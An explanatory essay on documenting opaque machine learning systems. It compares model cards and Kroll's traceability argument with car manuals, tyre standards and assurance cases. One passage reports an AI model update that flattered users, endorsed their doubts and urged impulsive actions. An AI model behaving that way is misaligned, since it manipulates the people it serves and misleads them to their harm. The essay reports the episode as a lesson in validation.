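# Can machine learning systems be given manuals? Documentation and the usable black box

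## What do "black box" and "manual" mean?

A black box is a device that a person knows by its inputs and outputs, without knowing its inner workings. Most technology is a black box to most of its users. Few drivers could describe what happens between the brake pedal and the wheel, and few patients with a pacemaker could explain its circuit. They rely on what manufacturers, mechanics and doctors tell them, who in turn rely on manuals, datasheets and standards. Many people also call machine learning systems black boxes. These are computer programs whose behaviour is calculated from large amounts of data rather than set by rules that a programmer wrote. Engineers, lawyers and philosophers disagree about whether anyone could write a good manual for such a system.

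The phrase "black box" comes from electrical engineering. W. Ross Ashby's *An Introduction to Cybernetics* (1956) describes the original problem, in which an engineer is given a sealed box with terminals. He may apply any voltage to the inputs and observe the outputs, and has to work out what he can about the contents. Sometimes the box was real, as when someone had to decide whether to send a defective secret bomb-sight for repair or scrap it, without opening it. Ashby also gives the more familiar example of a child who learns to open a door by working the handle and watching the latch, without seeing the mechanism between them.

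A person in that position can learn about the box only from a record of what went in and what came out. Ashby calls this record a protocol and argues that everything an experimenter can learn about the box comes from reworking that record. A manual spares the user this work, because someone who has already run the trials, or who knows the mechanism, has written down what the user needs.

Whether a thing is a black box depends on who is using it. Consider a car's anti-lock brakes. The driver knows that the pedal slows the car and judders in an emergency stop. The mechanic knows that a control unit reads the speed of each wheel and briefly releases the brake pressure when a wheel is about to lock. She can read the unit's fault codes and replace it, but she will rarely know the program inside. The designer of the braking system knows the program and the reasons for its thresholds, but buys the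 microchip that runs it from another firm and knows the chip from its datasheet. The driver may also know how his car behaves on the steep lane outside his house, which the designer has never seen. For him the brakes are a usable black box, meaning one that comes with enough true information for a user to rely on it within stated limits.

A system is opaque when some person cannot understand it. The philosopher Paul Humphreys, whom Creel quotes in *Transparency in Complex Computational Systems*, defines a process as opaque relative to a person X at a time t if X does not know at t all of its "epistemically relevant elements", roughly, everything about the process that bears on whether to believe its result. The claim that a model is opaque is therefore incomplete until one adds who cannot understand what. Hanna Wallach of Microsoft Research raised the same point at a conference session that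 Bennie Mols reported for Communications of the ACM, asking to whom a system should be transparent, and in what fashion. Anders Sandberg, then at Oxford, replied that the buyer of a gadget needs it to work for his purposes, its programmer needs to know why certain inputs lead to certain outputs, and a lawyer needs to know who is liable.

### How engineers train a model

A machine learning model is a mathematical function with adjustable numbers called parameters. *How Complexity Contributes to Learning Opacity in Machine Learning* (Stein and Raidl, 2026) describes the standard procedure for training a neural network, a function built from many small connected units called neurons. Most of its parameters are weights, which set how strongly one neuron acts on the next. Programmers choose the number of neurons and their arrangement, and start the weights at arbitrary values. They collect examples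 that each pair an input x with the right output y, such as a picture of an animal with the animal's name. They also choose a loss function, such as the squared difference (y − f(x))², to measure how far the model's output f(x) is from y. A learning algorithm then calculates which direction to move each weight to reduce the average loss on the examples, moves each weight slightly in that direction, and repeats the process many times. Finally, the programmers test the model on examples they held back from training. If it does well, they accept it. Otherwise, they change the settings and start again.

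A model with a single weight is enough to show the step. Let f(x) = wx, let w start at 2, and let the only training example pair the input 3 with the output 9. The model's output is 6, so the squared loss is 9. The slope of the loss with respect to w is 2(wx − y)x, which is −18. The algorithm multiplies the slope by a small number, the "learning rate", and subtracts the result from w. With a learning rate of 0.01, w rises from 2 to 2.18, the output becomes 6.54, and the loss falls to about 6.05. After enough rounds, w settles at 3 without a programmer entering that value.

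In this toy case anyone can see what the final number means. A large language model has billions of weights, and for most of its training the input is a stretch of text and the right output is whatever comes next. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, this first stage takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, and developers then train the model further on selected examples and on feedback about its outputs. The procedure is well understood, and *Apriori Knowledge in an Era of Computational Opacity* (2024) notes that students in a first machine learning course often have to program it themselves. But programmers do not write the content of the finished model. OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, similarly says in *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025) that its researchers design the rules of training and the specific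 behaviours emerge from them.

### Three sources of opacity

The usual classification of why people fail to understand a system is Jenna Burrell's from 2016. *Black Boxes in Black Hole Imaging* (2026) summarises its three sources of opacity as corporate or state secrecy, technical illiteracy, and scale and complexity.

Opacity by secrecy occurs when someone who has the information withholds it. Ignacio Cofone's June 2026 essay *The Black Box is Usually a Choice* gives the example of nH Predict, a tool that a subsidiary of the American insurer UnitedHealth used to predict how long elderly patients would need care after a hospital stay. Managers set staff a target of keeping rehabilitation stays within 1% of the tool's predictions, and some patients lost coverage for care that their own doctors had judged necessary. The company resisted disclosure for years, until a federal court ordered it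 in March 2026 to hand over policies, training materials and records of its internal review board. According to the lawsuit, fewer than one patient in five hundred appealed, but about nine in ten of the appealed denials were reversed. These figures come from one side of a legal dispute, but they illustrate Cofone's point that a company can disclose such numbers without revealing any of its code.

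Lack of expertise is a different obstacle, because the information may be fully available. A statistician could understand how many scoring systems work when the people being scored and their lawyers could not. Specialists face the same problem outside their own field. Creel mentions scientists who work across disciplines or run software packages they did not write.

That leaves complexity, which can make a system opaque even to people with both access and training. Creel confines her analysis to it, and one of her cases is the Large Hadron Collider, the particle accelerator near Geneva. Its physicists keep about 100 of the 600 million collision events they detect each second. Some of them considered giving this sorting to deep learning, which uses neural networks with many layers. Even physicists with the code, the data and doctorates in the subject could not then reconstruct why the system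 had kept one event and discarded another, and some called the prospect "a nightmare". *Deep Learning Opacity in Scientific Discovery* (2022) argues that a neural network is fully transparent in a mathematical sense, since anyone with the file can write out every operation in it, but that in general no one can read that expression as an intelligible account of the thing the network is about. The philosopher Anders Søgaard divides this expert-level opacity into inference-opacity, which concerns why an input leads to an output, and training-opacity, which concerns how the data produced the parameters.

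A system can be opaque to a patient for all of these reasons at once, and each calls for a different remedy. Disclosure addresses secrecy, while plain writing or an expert's interpretation addresses a lack of expertise. For complexity, Cofone recommends as much partial disclosure as possible, since engineers who cannot explain a particular output can still report what data they used, how they tested the system and how often it errs. Such reports are useful, but it is much less clear that they amount to the kind of manual a driver gets with a car.

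### Four kinds of technical document

In everyday speech "manual" covers several documents, which engineers keep apart because their readers have different jobs to do.

| Document | Main reader | Purpose | What it might contain on anti-lock brakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Owner's manual | The driver | To use the product safely and notice when something is wrong | The meaning of the warning lamp |
| Service manual | The mechanic | To inspect, diagnose and repair | Fault codes, minimum thickness of the brake disc |
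| Component datasheet | An engineer building the part into something larger | To judge whether the part is suitable and to connect it correctly | Supply voltage and temperature range of a wheel-speed sensor |
| Specification | Designers, suppliers and testers | To fix what the system must do, so that someone can check it | The longest acceptable stopping distance |

A car owner's manual contains almost nothing about how the car works, because drivers need only to know how to operate it and what its limits are. A mechanic needs to know what each part does and how to remove it, but not why the designer chose it.

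Datasheets and specifications are easy to confuse because both consist largely of numbers. A datasheet gives a component's measured characteristics and limits, often as a typical value with a range around it. A specification defines what a system must do, so that someone can check whether the system does it. A part can therefore match its datasheet and still fail the specification of the car an engineer bought it for.

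*The Fallacy of Inscrutability* (Kroll, 2018) describes how engineers develop specifications in safety-critical fields such as aviation. They begin with properties that must always hold, such as that a control surface on the aircraft responds whenever the pilot moves the matching control. From these they derive narrower requirements, such as that several actuators must drive the surface so that it can still move if one fails. Software developers similarly test a program against its specification. The tester can do this without looking inside the program, but she needs the specification to tell a wrong output from a surprising one.

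Machine learning researchers have borrowed some of this vocabulary and changed its meaning. In their usage, a "datasheet" usually describes a dataset. They call the document that describes a trained model's intended use, performance and limits a "model card".

### Six questions for a manual

A document, whatever its title, makes a black box usable only if readers can use it to answer six questions. These questions are the standard for every document discussed in the rest of this report. The answers below are for anti-lock brakes.

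1. **What is the product for?** It lets the driver keep steering during an emergency stop. It does not let anyone take a corner faster.
2. **In what conditions does it work?** Engineers call the stated range of inputs and circumstances the operating conditions. On loose gravel or deep snow, a car with anti-lock brakes may need a longer distance to stop than a car without them.
3. **How well does it work?** A useful answer is a stopping distance from a stated speed, on a stated surface, with a stated load.
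4. **How does it fail?** If the anti-lock function fails, a lamp normally lights and the ordinary brakes go on working. A leak of brake fluid is another matter, because it can take away the ordinary brakes as well.
5. **What should the user do when it fails?** With the anti-lock lamp alone, drive gently to a workshop. With a fluid leak, stop.
6. **What changes when someone alters the product, or when it ages?** Pads wear thin, brake fluid absorbs water and boils at a lower temperature, and wheels of the wrong size upset the speed readings.

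All six also apply to a trained model, and some, including purpose, become harder. Cofone points out that a system that predicts what a patient will cost differs from one that predicts what care the patient needs, and a buyer can mistake the first for the second.

A model can depend on operating conditions that are hidden in its data. At the session Mols reported on, Microsoft researcher Rich Caruana described a model that estimated the risk that a pneumonia patient would die. It rated patients with a history of asthma as lower risk than others. The pattern in the records was real, but it existed because asthma patients received care faster. A hospital that used the model to decide whom to admit could have denied these patients the care that lowered their risk. The manual needed to state that the model was valid only while asthma patients were treated first, a condition nobody could have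 inferred from the model's accuracy.

A single accuracy figure can also mislead by hiding differences between groups. Wallach's example was a model that is right 95% of the time overall, but is perfect for white men and right only half the time for everyone else. This happens if everyone else makes up a tenth of the test cases. For a person in that tenth, the relevant accuracy is 50%, which is no better than a coin toss if there are two possible answers.

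As for failure, patients whom nH Predict wrongly cut off could appeal, but hardly any did. Change raises another difficulty, because a developer can replace a model overnight without renaming the product. *A moving target in AI-assisted decision-making* (2025) calls the resulting problem update opacity, meaning that the user cannot understand how the new version handles the same inputs differently from the old one.

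Kroll and others hold that the makers of a system can always explain what it is for, how they built it and why they judged it fit for use. They therefore attribute any remaining opacity to the makers' choices and documentation. By contrast, OpenAI's *Extracting concepts from GPT‑4* (2024) argues that engineers can assess a car's safety from the specifications of its components, but cannot reason about a neural network's safety in the same way, because nobody designs the network directly or can easily break it down into identifiable parts.

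## Why would opacity be a failure of documentation?

Kroll's 2018 paper gives the fullest defence of the view that makers cause their systems' opacity. He was arguing against critics who wanted to keep black-box software out of important decisions. As he describes them, these critics find a system's inner workings too complicated to follow and conclude that nobody can account for what the system does. Kroll calls this a category error, because the critics look to the tool for an account that only the people who chose it can give.

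### The argument in five steps

Kroll's reasoning is spread over the whole paper. Written out as a list, it looks like this:

1. People build a software system for a purpose, and they make choices and assumptions as they do so. This is as true of a system that learns from data as of one that programmers write by hand.
2. Before the system goes into use, someone judges it fit for that purpose.
3. That judgement rests on reasons to believe that the system will do the job.
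4. Those who made the judgement can write their reasons down, and others can check them.
5. So if nobody can account for a system in use, either its makers never had adequate reasons, which is bad engineering, or they have reasons and are withholding them.

The argument depends mostly on steps 2 and 3. Kroll says that some effort to choose the right tool goes into every system, "at least at an informal level". That is plausible, but an informal judgement can rest on a sales pitch. Kroll knows this, and complains that developers too often run a learning algorithm on some data without considering what the results are supposed to capture. So step 3 is sometimes false as a description of what makers do. It works better as a demand that nobody deploy a system without reasons that would survive inspection.

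The record Kroll wants goes well beyond the program's code, since he considers disclosing the code neither necessary nor sufficient for understanding. It should cover who set the requirements and how, which alternatives they considered and why they rejected them, and the evidence that the finished system meets its requirements. If the system has a bad effect, a reader should be able to find out whether another design would have avoided it.

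He has less faith in software that generates an explanation for each of its outputs. Such software can justify a wrong answer as readily as a right one, and people tend to believe a machine's output, so a plausible explanation can make an error harder to catch.

### Understanding by design and understanding by measurement

Logicians can define a set intensionally, by giving a rule for membership, or extensionally, by listing the members. "The even numbers between 1 and 9" and "2, 4, 6 and 8" pick out the same set. Kroll applies the distinction to software. Knowing a system's goals, requirements and design choices gives someone an intensional understanding of it, while measuring its inputs, outputs and outcomes gives an extensional one. Outsiders can often gain an extensional understanding even when the makers refuse to talk.

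One of Kroll's examples is COMPAS, a risk score that American courts use in bail decisions. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica compared people's scores with their later arrests. Among those the police did not arrest again, black people had received a high-risk rating nearly twice as often as white people. Kroll gives an intensional explanation for this extensional finding: the gap follows mathematically from the two groups' different arrest rates and a design requirement that a score should mean the same risk for everyone.

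For example, suppose there are two groups, A and B, of 1,000 people each. In both groups, the police re-arrest 60% of the people rated high-risk and 20% of those rated low-risk. The overall re-arrest rate is 50% in group A and 30% in group B.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Rated high-risk | 750 | 250 |
| Re-arrested in total | 0.6 × 750 + 0.2 × 250 = 500 | 0.6 × 250 + 0.2 × 750 = 300 |
| Not re-arrested in total | 500 | 700 |
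| Rated high-risk but not re-arrested | 300 | 100 |
| Share of the not re-arrested who were rated high-risk | 60% | about 14% |

A high score means the same thing in both groups, yet people in group A who stay out of trouble are about four times as likely to get one as those in the other group. No change to the tool's formula would close this gap while the arrest rates and the meaning of the scores stayed the same. This example supports Kroll's argument, because the fact that matters most to a defendant is in the design requirement and the arrest statistics, and a reader could know every number inside the model without noticing it.

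### Tests, aircraft and malpractice

Kroll also counts tests as documentation. A software test is a short program that gives the main program a chosen input and checks the output against the specification. For a tax calculator, a test might check that an income just under the threshold yields a tax of zero. Many engineers regard tests as the best and most current description of a program, and some write them before the program, so that they serve as its specification. A test fails when it no longer matches the program, while a written description can go out of date unnoticed. A reviewer who reads the tests also learns what the developers did not think to check.

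The tax test works because the law fixes the right answer for every income. A picture classifier is usually tested on labelled examples, and its developers expect it to get a certain share wrong. Such tests measure how often it errs on those pictures but provide no rule for the next one. Kroll himself says the question of how to test learned systems, given access to their insides, is "far from settled".

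His comparison with aviation comes in a footnote answering Burrell's point that complexity can make a system opaque. He argues that plenty of complex systems, including those in aircraft, carry robust guarantees of safety or performance, so opacity from complexity is also a choice. Engineers in such fields deliver software with an assurance case, a document meant to convince a sceptical expert that the software works as intended. The comparison refutes the idea that size alone makes a system impossible to account for. It is weaker for a trained network, because an aircraft's guarantees depend on engineers having derived its parts from requirements, and nobody derives a network's parameters that way. Whether this difference matters depends on which properties are enough to make a network opaque, a question that *On the Opacity of Deep Neural Networks* (Søgaard, 2024) addresses.

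Kroll calls it "malpractice" to put inadequate technology to use, or to fail to make a system reproducible when it should be. Computers are deterministic, so engineers can build even a system that uses random numbers so that they can replay what it did. The model for the charge is medicine, where doctors cannot foresee every outcome but still answer for care below the standard of their profession. A mistake is malpractice only if it leads to a bad outcome that more responsible conduct would have avoided. In 2018 Kroll considered the question of what counts as responsible enough "almost entirely unexplored", which leaves a gap in his argument. Without such a standard, nobody can say whether a given failure came from bad engineering or from the limits of what engineers can know.

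### A weak thesis and a strong thesis

A reader could draw a weak or a strong thesis from this. The weak thesis is that much of the opacity people complain about would disappear if makers kept proper records and disclosed them. The strong thesis is that all opacity would then disappear, because none is inherent in any system.

There is good evidence for the weak thesis. In *Rulemaking and Inscrutable Automated Decision Tools*, the legal scholar Strandburg (2019) examined which parts of a learned decision tool its makers could explain. The makers of a bail tool, for example, could say which part of the decision they had automated, what the tool predicts (perhaps re-arrest within two years, as a stand-in for danger to the public), which facts about a person go into the prediction, and how far a judge may depart from the score. They could also record where the training data came from, whom it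 covered, how they tested the tool and why they thought the results good enough. Strandburg finds no technical barriers to any of this, only commercial ones, because agencies often buy such tools from outside suppliers under confidentiality agreements.

The nH Predict case shows how much such records can matter. Cofone reports that, according to a United States Senate investigation, the insurer's rate of denials for care after a hospital stay more than doubled once it began using the tool. The figure was in the company's own files. He also examines the common defence of opacity, that people would game a system if they knew how it worked. This is a danger only if people can easily change what the system measures without improving. Someone who pays every bill on time for years to raise a credit score, for example, has become a better borrower.

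Chatbots have parts of this kind too. In *The Black Box Myth*, Salvaggio (2025) points to the system prompt, text that the developer places before the user's words and that users normally do not see. He traces the distinctive manner of xAI's chatbot, Grok, to one line of plain English in its prompt, which instructed it to challenge mainstream narratives if necessary. Someone unaware of that line could easily have attributed this manner to something mysterious in the network. Salvaggio calls such things design decisions and distinguishes them from the question of how a network's internal connections produce its text, which he agrees is still open.

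Outsiders can arguably know less about secret, hand-written software than about a learned model. Programmers who write a large system by hand know its logic, and if their employer keeps the code secret, outsiders know almost none of it. A trained model's parameters are as unreadable to its makers as to everyone else, so the makers' advantage is limited to the data, the choice and settings of the model, and the features they defined. The training code is often short and uses standard libraries, so a small team of auditors could examine it, and a company would find it harder to claim that an audit would reveal its trade secrets.

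The argument depends on someone requiring the audits. It also understates what insiders know. The makers of a large language model can compare versions, search the training data and look up what the training rewarded, while outsiders can do this only if the company lets them. Where the makers know as little as users about what the parameters mean, neither can write that part of the manual.

Kroll's own concessions count against the strong thesis. He grants that learned systems are generally "difficult to understand at a mechanistic level", and that mathematics limits what anyone can find out by examining even ordinary programs. For instance, no general method can decide, for every possible program, whether it will ever stop. He answers that designers can avoid both problems. A programmer can write a loop that stops after a thousand rounds, and then nobody needs the general method. A company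 can likewise decline to use a learned model where it cannot justify one. Kroll says that if the company uses the model anyway, the resulting opacity is its choice, "perhaps one born of laziness".

Kroll's premises support the claim that nobody is forced to use an opaque system, but not the claim that a system in use has no opacity of its own. Whoever chooses an opaque model may be to blame for that choice, but blaming them doesn't make the model easier to understand. Similarly, a man who buys a safe that nobody can open is at fault for owning it, but he still can't open it. Kroll's most careful wording is that no system is "wholly inscrutable", which is compatible with part of a system being wholly inscrutable.

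The part Strandburg identifies is the mapping from inputs to outputs, the rule by which the model gets from the facts of a case to its answer. When an American agency proposes an ordinary written regulation, the public can read it and work out how it would apply to any unusual case they think of. They have nothing comparable to read when a model's mapping is very complex.

Her account of the pneumonia study, in which asthma patients appeared to be at low risk, shows the consequences of this. The researchers had trained neural networks and a simpler model on the same records. The networks were more accurate, but people could read the simpler model, which is how the researchers found the asthma error. The experts on the project could in principle have foreseen the error from what they knew about the data, but they did not. The networks presumably had the same flaw, and the researchers worried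 that the networks had also learned other dangerous patterns that the readable model did not show.

One of Kroll's examples has the same difficulty. He imagines a lender whose model has learned that well-dressed people repay their loans, and says a proper review should reject it because nice clothes do not make anyone creditworthy. Reviewers would see clothing in the records if it were a column in the lender's data, but not if the input were a photograph, which the records would list only as "photograph". Strandburg describes a real image model that researchers trained to tell wolves from dogs. It did well on its training pictures but failed on a larger set, because nearly all the wolves in training had been standing in snow and the model was relying on the snow. Almost everyone spotted this once the researchers showed them an approximate explanation of the model's logic. In this case, analyzing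 the model exposed a fault that a list of its inputs would have missed.

### What a record leaves out

Ananny and Crawford's *Seeing without knowing* (2018) sets out ten limits of transparency as a way of holding systems to account. Kroll could accept several of them, which concern what people do with information. Disclosure achieves little if nobody has the power to act on it. An organisation can hide the one important page in hundreds of reams of paper. Individuals who have to find, read and judge the documents may lack the time or the training. Kroll likewise says that good audit data will not lead to accountability if the authorities fail to act on it.

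Two of the other limits are harder for Kroll to answer. The first is technical. When commercial cameras and face-recognition programs failed on people with dark skin, engineers with full access to the systems could not say exactly where the fault lay. The second is that systems change, so even complete disclosure of code and data describes a model only at one moment. Ananny and Crawford conclude that people should examine software, institutions and users together instead of looking only inside the software. Kroll also wants to look beyond the software, but he expects to find the makers' reasons there.

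Suppose that they are, and that the makers have written every one of them down. Such records should make the system traceable, which in Kroll's later paper *Outlining Traceability* (2021) means that they connect how and why people made it with what it did, well enough to explain its behaviour. An older definition of traceability from the technical standards, quoted in *From Traceability to Justifiability* (2026), is the degree to which each element of a software product "establishes its reason for existing". In a hand-written program, an engineer can trace a line of code to the requirement it serves. For a weight in a trained network, the only such reason is that its value helped to reduce the loss, which is true of every weight and doesn't explain what any particular one is for.

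A full record of why a model was released can also leave out how the model will behave. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) documents one such case. On 25 April 2025 the company released an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT. The new version flattered its users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions. OpenAI began to withdraw it three days later.

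The company had followed all of Kroll's steps. It had published a statement of how its models should behave, which discouraged sycophancy. Its standard evaluations generally looked good, and the small number of users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers said that the model felt slightly off. The managers weighed this against the evaluation and trial results and released the update, a decision the company later called "the wrong call". Its early assessment was that several training changes, each of which had looked beneficial alone, had together made the model more prone to flattery. One of them was a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The reasons for the release were real and could be checked, but they gave a false picture of the product.

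Kroll has a good reply in this case. OpenAI had discussed the risk of sycophancy for some time, and its rules discouraged it, yet none of the tests that decided the release measured it. On his view, this is inadequate validation, which a responsible process exists to prevent. OpenAI more or less agreed, since it promised to add such tests and to let behavioural problems block future releases.

The reply is weaker when nobody could have known what to test for. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes how the company's models developed a habit of mentioning goblins and gremlins. Use of the word "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175% after the release of GPT-5.1. Some months later, analysts noticed that an optional "Nerdy" personality accounted for 2.5% of all responses but 66.7% of the mentions of goblins. They found in the training records that the reward meant to encourage this personality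 had tended to give higher scores to answers with such creatures in 76.2% of the datasets they checked. The habit had then spread to answers given without the Nerdy setting. OpenAI removed the reward, but GPT-5.5 had already started training and had the habit as well.

This is traceability working much as Kroll hopes. Good records let people explain a strange behaviour and remove its cause, but only after millions of users had seen the behaviour, and a manual has to describe a product's failures before they happen. Kroll claims only that makers who cannot foresee exactly how a system will act in the world can still review, manage and constrain it, and that regular measurement in use is part of the job. This is enough for a harmless verbal habit. In a hospital, measurement may reveal an unforeseen failure only after it has injured patients. In that case, Kroll's position implies that the makers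 need better reasons for using the model before they start, or should not use it at all.

His argument also works best for a system with one settled purpose. A bail score predicts one thing, and its makers can collect evidence on whether it does so well enough. After withdrawing the GPT-4o update, OpenAI said that people had come to use ChatGPT for deeply personal advice, which the company had seen much less of a year earlier and had not made a primary focus. A judgement that such a model is fit for use has to cover purposes that its users find after the release.

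## What stands behind a car's manual?

Kroll asks the makers of learned systems to keep the kind of records that engineers in other fields already keep. Cars are a good example of what such records do, because car manuals are short and drivers' lives depend on them. A driver has reason to believe a line in the manual because of its backing, the theory, tests, standards and records that support it. She rarely sees this backing, but even an ordinary line has a great deal of it.

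### The recommended tyre pressure

A placard on the pillar beside the driver's seat of an American car gives the recommended pressure for cold tyres, say 200 kilopascals (29 pounds per square inch). Manufacturers must put it there under Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standard 110, *Tire selection and rims* in the Code of Federal Regulations (2016), and they may not choose the figure freely.

To find which pressures are lawful, engineers calculate two loads for each tyre. For the normal load, they start with the weight of the car, its equipment and a full tank of fuel. If the car has five seats, they add three people of 68 kg each, two in front and one behind. For the maximum load, they count a person in every seat and all the luggage the car can officially carry. In both cases, they divide the weight on each axle by two to get the load on each tyre. A tyre's load rating is the greatest load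 its maker allows at a given pressure. At the pressure on the placard, the maximum load must not exceed this rating, and the normal load must not exceed 94% of it.

Suppose each front tyre of a small car carries 460 kg normally and 470 kg at most. The two figures are close because extra passengers and luggage mostly sit towards the back. The load ratings in this example are also invented.

| Cold pressure | Load rating | 94% of the load rating | Maximum load (470 kg) | Normal load (460 kg) |
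|---|---|---|---|---|
| 180 kPa | 475 kg | 446.5 kg | Within the rating | Over the 94% limit |
| 200 kPa | 500 kg | 470 kg | Within the rating | Within the 94% limit |

The manufacturer is not allowed to recommend 180 kPa, even though the tyre could carry the fully loaded car at that pressure. The rule keeps some of the tyre's strength in reserve, and the size of that reserve is partly negotiated. *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Tires* (2003) records that the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, which writes these standards, had proposed a limit of 85%. The agency relaxed several of its proposals after the industry objected to the cost.

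Load ratings come from the tyre maker or from tables that industry bodies publish. The tyres then have to pass the tests in Standard 139, *New pneumatic radial tires for light vehicles* in the Code of Federal Regulations (2011). For the endurance test, a technician inflates an ordinary car tyre to only 180 kPa and presses it against a large spinning drum in a room at 32 to 38°C. The tyre runs at 120 km/h for four hours at 85% of its maximum load, six hours at 90% and 24 hours at 100%, covering 4,080 km without stopping. It fails if the technician can see any cracking or separation afterwards, or if it has lost more than 5% of its pressure. The technician then lowers the same tyre's pressure to 140 kPa and runs it fully loaded for another 90 minutes. A different tyre goes through a high-speed test that ends with half an hour at 160 km/h.

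NHTSA chose 140 kPa because, with ordinary car tyres, the dashboard warning lamp must come on before the pressure falls below that level. A driver who sees the lamp on a motorway therefore has good reason to think the tyre will last until she reaches a garage.

### Why a few tests are enough

The tests cover only a few combinations of speed, load, pressure and temperature, and hardly any real journey matches them. The tests are still informative because engineers know what destroys a tyre. Compressed air carries most of the car's weight. With too little air or too much weight, the tyre bends more as it rolls, which heats the rubber. FMCSA (2016), the American agency for truck safety, warns operators that this heat and the accompanying internal damage can make a tyre fail. A tyre that survives a day and a half of heat, full load and low pressure will therefore very probably survive gentler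 use. Crash records fit this explanation, since NHTSA found that tyre problems in fatal crashes were most common among light trucks in the southern states in summer.

Theory also explains why the placard gives the pressure for cold tyres. The pressure of air in a closed space rises as the air warms, and at 200 kPa a rise of 10°C adds about 10 kPa, so a driver who checked her tyres after a long journey could easily miss that they were short of air.

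Tyres also wear out in a known way. Each has at least six small ridges in its grooves, which become level with the tread when about 1.6 mm of tread is left, so anyone can check for wear without knowing anything about rubber. A mechanic can read the size and maximum load on the sidewall and fit another company's tyre, and the placard is still correct. In Britain, cars more than three years old need an annual inspection. Cormack, in *Black boxes on wheels*, points out that even the inspectors mostly examine inputs and outputs rather than how the car links them. This is enough for tyres and brakes because somebody else has already worked out which measurements indicate danger.

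The system can still fail. In 2000 Firestone recalled millions of tyres, many of them on Ford Explorers, after treads had peeled off at speed. Reported deaths eventually reached 271. Firestone argued that Ford's recommended tyre pressure of 26 pounds per square inch was too low and had let the tyres overheat. Ford replied that Goodyear tyres had hardly ever failed on the same model at the same pressure.

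Firestone's tyres had met the federal standard, but the standard was out of date. NHTSA had not substantively revised it since 1967, when more than 99% of American car tyres had cords that crossed each other at an angle. Radial tyres, whose cords run straight across, had since replaced nearly all of these, and they passed the old tests easily. From 1996 to 1998, manufacturers ran one of those tests nearly 19,000 times on radial tyres without a failure, so it was no use for distinguishing good tyres from bad ones.

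Congress ordered NHTSA to write new rules, and the agency expected manufacturers would have to change 5% to 11% of their tyres. It also wanted a test for ageing but had little data of its own. It believed tyre companies regularly ran such tests, but they did not disclose their results. NHTSA postponed the ageing test. So even for tyres, which engineers understand well, company secrecy limited what the public could know.

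### Assurance cases and stated assumptions

Most of a car's electronics need more than a few tests on a drum. An anti-lock braking system, for instance, has sensors, valves and a control program, which can fail separately or together. Engineers therefore write an assurance case, the kind of document Kroll pointed to in aviation. They start with a general claim, such as "the system will never release the brakes for longer than it should", and divide it into narrower claims about the sensors, the valves, the program and the power supply. They support each one with a calculation, a test or a feature of the design. A reviewer who disagrees can then say exactly where the argument goes wrong.

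The value of an assurance case depends on how carefully people prepare it. In 2006 a British Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan and crashed, killing all 14 people on board. The Nimrod had a safety case, completed the year before. Charles Haddon-Cave, the lawyer who led the official review, found that the people who prepared it had assumed from the start that an aircraft with decades of service must be safe. They missed the danger of fuel reaching a hot pipe, which was the probable cause of the fire.

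The main standard for car electronics is ISO 26262, which the International Organization for Standardization first issued in 2011. Engineers who follow it rate each hazard by how badly it could injure someone, how often the car is in a situation where the hazard could cause harm, and how easily the driver could keep control. For hazards with the highest rating, random hardware faults should cause a dangerous failure less than about once in a hundred million hours of operation.

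A chip maker can't do this analysis for a whole car, because it doesn't know which car its chip will end up in. Under ISO 26262, it may instead develop the chip as a "safety element out of context". It assumes a use for the chip, lists its assumptions in a safety manual and argues that the chip is safe if they hold. It might assume, for example, that a separate circuit will reset the chip if its program hangs. An engineer who builds the chip into a brake controller has to check that her design includes such a circuit. If it doesn't, the chip maker's argument doesn't apply to her product. The chip is a usable black box for her because she can do all this without knowing how it works inside.

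### Volkswagen and Toyota

None of this helps if the documents are false. From 2008 Volkswagen sold diesel cars in the United States with software that recognised the official emissions test by its pattern, in which a car on rollers follows a fixed schedule of speeds while the steering wheel hardly moves. During the test, the software ran the exhaust cleaning at full strength. On the road it cut the cleaning back, and the cars emitted up to 40 times the legal limit of nitrogen oxides. Volkswagen had told the regulators that the cars complied. About 11 million cars worldwide had the software.

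Researchers at West Virginia University found the discrepancy by putting measuring equipment in the cars and driving them on ordinary roads. Volkswagen gave regulators misleading explanations for more than a year before it admitted the truth in September 2015. The case is a clear example of opacity by secrecy, because people inside the company knew exactly what the program did. The researchers could expose the problem without seeing any code. The law already specified what to measure and the legal limit, so they needed only a test that the software would not detect.

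Toyota's case is harder to interpret. In 2009 and 2010 the company recalled millions of cars after reports that some had accelerated against the driver's wishes. Toyota blamed floor mats that trapped the accelerator pedal, and pedals that stuck. Critics suspected the electronic throttle, in which a computer, rather than a cable, connects the pedal to the engine. NHTSA asked engineers at NASA to investigate. In a ten-month study, they examined more than 280,000 lines of code. They reported in 2011 that they had found no electronic fault that could explain the dangerous cases, but said this did not prove there was none.

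Two years later, an Oklahoma jury heard a different account from Michael Barr, a software expert who had studied the car's code on behalf of the victims of a 2007 Toyota Camry crash. He testified that a single corrupted bit of memory could stop the part of the program that controlled the throttle and leave the throttle open. He said some safeguards depended on the same part and would stop with it. The jury found against Toyota, which then settled. A fault like this leaves little trace, so nobody could show directly that it had happened in that car.

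These experts had the code, all of it written by people, yet they disagreed about what it could do. So systems that aren't learned can also be opaque to experts. Kroll could fairly reply that Barr was describing bad engineering, with tangled code that broke the industry's own rules. Barr could also name each step from the corrupted bit to the runaway car, so other engineers could check his explanation. Toyota meanwhile gave its newer cars a function that cuts engine power when the driver presses the brake and accelerator together. A safeguard like this helps no matter which expert was right, as long as it doesn't depend on the part that fails.

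### What the manual says about driver assistance

Many new cars use a trained neural network to find lanes, vehicles and pedestrians in camera images. Their manuals are much vaguer about this than about tyres. Tesla's owner's manuals, for example, list conditions in which the Autosteer steering feature may not work as intended, such as heavy rain, glare or unclear lane markings, but warn that the list is not exhaustive. Unlike the maximum load on a tyre placard, the list doesn't tell drivers when they can rely on the feature, so they have to watch the road and be ready to take over at any moment.

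Engineers call the operating conditions of such a feature its operational design domain. It may cover the type of road, the range of speeds, the weather, the light and the region. The domain matters more at higher levels of automation. In a Level 2 system, such as Autosteer with cruise control, the car steers and changes speed while a human driver supervises and has to notice if the car leaves the domain. A Level 4 system, such as a robotaxi that works only in one city, needs no supervision within its domain and has to bring itself to a safe state when it reaches the edge.

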